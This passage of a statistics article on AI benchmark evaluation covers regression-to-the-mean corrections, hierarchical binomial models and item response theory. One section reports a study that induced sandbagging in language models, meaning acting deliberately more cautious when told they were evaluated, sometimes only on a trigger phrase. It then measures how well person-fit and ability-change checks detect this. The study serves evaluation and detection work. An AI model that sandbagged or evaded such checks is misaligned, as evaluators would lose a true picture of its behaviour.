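An evaluator can recover part of the lost precision by measuring the gap on the same questions with and without the note, and using different questions for the baseline. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such pairing for comparing two models, and in its example pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. If there are no spare questions, the evaluator can use one run for the baseline and another for the gap. This removes the shared randomness in the answers, and luck in the choice of questions mostly cancels within the gap.

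### Correcting the slope

If a second baseline isn't available but the reliability is known, a formula that Blomqvist published in 1977 can correct the regression slope. For the slope of D = Y − X on X,

corrected slope = (observed slope + 1 − reliability) / reliability

In the constant-gap example with 100 questions, the observed slope is −0.5 and the reliability of X is 0.5. The corrected slope is (−0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 0, which is correct, because the true gap doesn't depend on ability.

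A wrong reliability gives a wrong answer. This is what the same observed slope of −0.5 becomes under different assumptions:

| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.25 | Capable models lose fewer points |
| 0.5 | 0 | No relationship |
| 0.6 | −0.17 | Capable models lose more points |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | Capable models lose many more points |

The reliability used in the correction also has to match the design. In the earlier example with the same 100 questions in both conditions, 9 of the 50 units of variance in the plain scores came from chance in the answers and 16 from the choice of questions. Only the 9 units cause a false slope, which is −9/50, or −0.18. The correct reliability therefore comes from repeated runs on the same questions. It is 41/50, or 0.82, and gives a corrected slope of zero. An evaluator who used the reliability from two different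 question sets, 0.5, would get a corrected slope of +0.64 and report that capable models hide far less. If the two conditions use separate questions, the reliability from different question sets is the correct one, and a reliability from repeated runs would correct too little.

Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can estimate the error variance from the number of questions. For a model with accuracy p on n separate questions, the error variance is p(1 − p)/n. The average of this value across models, divided by the observed variance, is the share of variance due to error. This somewhat overstates the error if all the models answer the same test.

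Even with the right reliability, the corrected slope is imprecise. In simulations with 100 cases, Fontanari and Santos found that its sampling variance was about twice that of the uncorrected slope, and with fewer than 50 cases it sometimes took extreme values. They also reanalysed telomere lengths in 111 blue tits (telomeres are the protective caps on chromosomes). Longer telomeres seemed to shorten faster, with a slope of 0.77. One published estimate of the reliability was 0.479, so measurement error alone would produce a slope of 0.52. The slope after Blomqvist's correction was coincidentally also 0.52, with a 95 percent interval from −0.32 to 1.08. Another published reliability, 0.398, would have given a corrected slope of 0.42.

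Fontanari and Santos therefore advise researchers to leave the slope uncorrected and compare it with reliability − 1, the value expected if the true change doesn't depend on the baseline. They calculate a confidence interval for the slope by resampling the cases. In the blue tits, the interval ran from 0.517 to 1.037, which only just included the 0.521 expected from measurement error alone. Leaving the slope uncorrected is the better choice for an evaluator with twenty models, who can also repeat the comparison for every plausible reliability.

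### Modelling the true scores together

A joint model estimates the true scores, their relationship and the errors at the same time. Psychologists often use a latent change model, which treats each observed score as a true score plus an error and estimates how the true change relates to the true baseline.

This model can't be estimated from only one score per condition. The data provide three numbers: the variance of X, the variance of Y and their covariance. The model has at least four unknowns: the variance of the true baselines, the variance of the true changes, their covariance and the error variance. Assuming that there is no error makes the model solvable, but it then reproduces the false slope. Fontanari and Santos warn that latent change models with two measurements are still vulnerable to regression to the mean. A second plain run solves the problem because its covariance with the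 first estimates the variance of the true baselines.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in trials with sicker patients. They judge sickness by the event rate in the control group, which they also use to calculate the benefit. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* describes the usual solution, which is to model how the true risks in the treated and control groups are related, and to model the measurement error separately.

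For a benchmark, each AI model takes the place of a trial. Let x be its number of correct answers to n plain questions, and y its number of correct answers to m different questions with the warning note:

x ~ Binomial(n, p)
y ~ Binomial(m, q)
log-odds(p) = θ
log-odds(q) = a + bθ + u

p and q are the model's true chances of success in the two conditions, and the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). θ is the model's true ability on the log-odds scale, and u is the part of its response to the note that is unrelated to ability. Both vary between models, usually with assumed normal distributions whose spread the analysis also estimates. The drop in log-odds doesn't depend on ability if b is 1, and is larger for more capable models if b is below 1. Because the binomial distribution determines how much error to expect from n questions, this statistical model works with one test per condition, provided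 that the questions are separate.

Such a model is called hierarchical because it estimates each AI model's ability and the distribution of abilities together. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related model for benchmark accuracies and notes that it reduces the influence of tasks with few questions. But a hierarchical model can't estimate b well from a handful of equally capable AI models. Similarly, in medicine, *Incorporating adjustments for variability in control group response rates in network meta-analysis* recommends adjusting for baseline risk when there are enough trials and their control groups differ.

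The log-odds scale helps with floor and ceiling effects because a small difference in accuracy near 0 or 100 percent is a large difference in log-odds. Suppose the note cuts every model's odds of a correct answer to a third. A model with 90 percent accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Accuracy falls from 50 to 25 percent in an average model and from 10 to 3.6 percent in a weak one. All three changes are equal on the log-odds scale, although the average model loses the most accuracy, 25 points compared with 15 for the strong model and 6 for the weak one.

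The choice of scale is still an assumption about how the note works. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, point out that a constant relative risk gives a straight line between untreated and treated risk, while a constant odds ratio gives a curve, and that researchers had chosen between them without a theoretical basis. On a four-option test, the evaluator should also account for guessing by setting p to 0.25 plus 0.75 times the chance of knowing the answer. If several models answer every question correctly, no scale can separate them, so the evaluator needs harder questions.

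### Item response models

Item response theory makes it possible to combine easy and hard questions on one scale. It models each answer instead of the total score. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model succeeds on a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. (These a and b are unrelated to those in the binomial model.) At θ = b the chance is 50 percent. Because the difficulties are part of the model, two AI models can answer different questions and still receive comparable scores. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* recommends linking tests of different difficulty in this way, using a simpler model without a, to overcome floors and ceilings.

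*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, written by two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models to up to 5,255 questions and counted the safe or truthful response as a success. Using the 134 models with complete data, they found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together, these explained 77 percent of the variance in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while a single factor explained 47 percent.

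The factors show which metrics overlap even though their formulas share no score. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

The study tested two checks for sandbagging, which here means looking safer than usual rather than less capable. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, either on all 196 HarmBench questions, only in the model's weakest category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The first check, called person-fit, flags unusual patterns such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, it caught 90 percent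 of the runs limited to one category and 97 percent of those with a trigger, but only 35 percent of those where the model was cautious throughout.

Person-fit doesn't subtract a baseline, so it can't share a baseline's error. The study's other check does, because it compares a model's ability on a new 40-question test with an earlier estimate. If the earlier estimate was too low by chance, an honest model will seem to have become more cautious. This check caught 84 percent of the runs with caution throughout. Together the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of each type, but using both means a false-alarm rate of at least 10 percent, the rate for person-fit alone. The sandbaggers were naive models following an instruction, and the researchers expect models trained to evade detection to be harder to catch.

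Replacing percentages with ability estimates doesn't remove shared error by itself. An estimated θ still contains error, so the difference between two estimates shares error with each of them, which distorts its correlation with either one. Cronbach and Furby made this point about estimated true scores in general, and advised that anyone interested in correlations "ought not to work from estimated scores". The analyst should instead give each model one ability for the plain condition and another for the condition with the note, and estimate the relationship between them within the item response model.

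This needs a lot of data. Even with nearly 200 models, the study had to restrict the question parameters to plausible values. The 25 questions on AdvBench that discriminated best in one half of the models kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination in the other half without this restriction, compared with 68 percent with it. An evaluator with twenty models would have to use question parameters estimated in a larger study.

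### Matching the method to the data

| Data available | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores and question counts only | Compare the observed slope with reliability − 1, for every plausible reliability | The answer may depend on the reliability assumed |
| One run, with results for each question | Split the questions between the baseline and the gap | Much less precise, and errors affecting the whole run remain |
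| Repeated runs on the questions used in both conditions | Compare the slope with run-to-run reliability − 1 | Assumes that the note doesn't change which questions are hard |
| A second plain test with new questions | Use it as the baseline | Real correlations look weaker |
| A trustworthy reliability and at least 100 models | Blomqvist's correction | Sensitive to a wrong reliability |
| Counts from separate questions in each condition | Hierarchical binomial model | Wide intervals if the models are few or similar |
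| Question-level answers from well over 100 models, or published question parameters | Item response model of both conditions together | New models may require new parameters |

An evaluator who has twenty models and can still collect data would probably gain most from a second plain test with new questions. The evaluator can then calculate the gap from the original questions, with and without the note, and the baseline from the new ones. Repeating part of the test would also help, because Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems gave a reasonable estimate of how much error came from the answers and how much from the questions.
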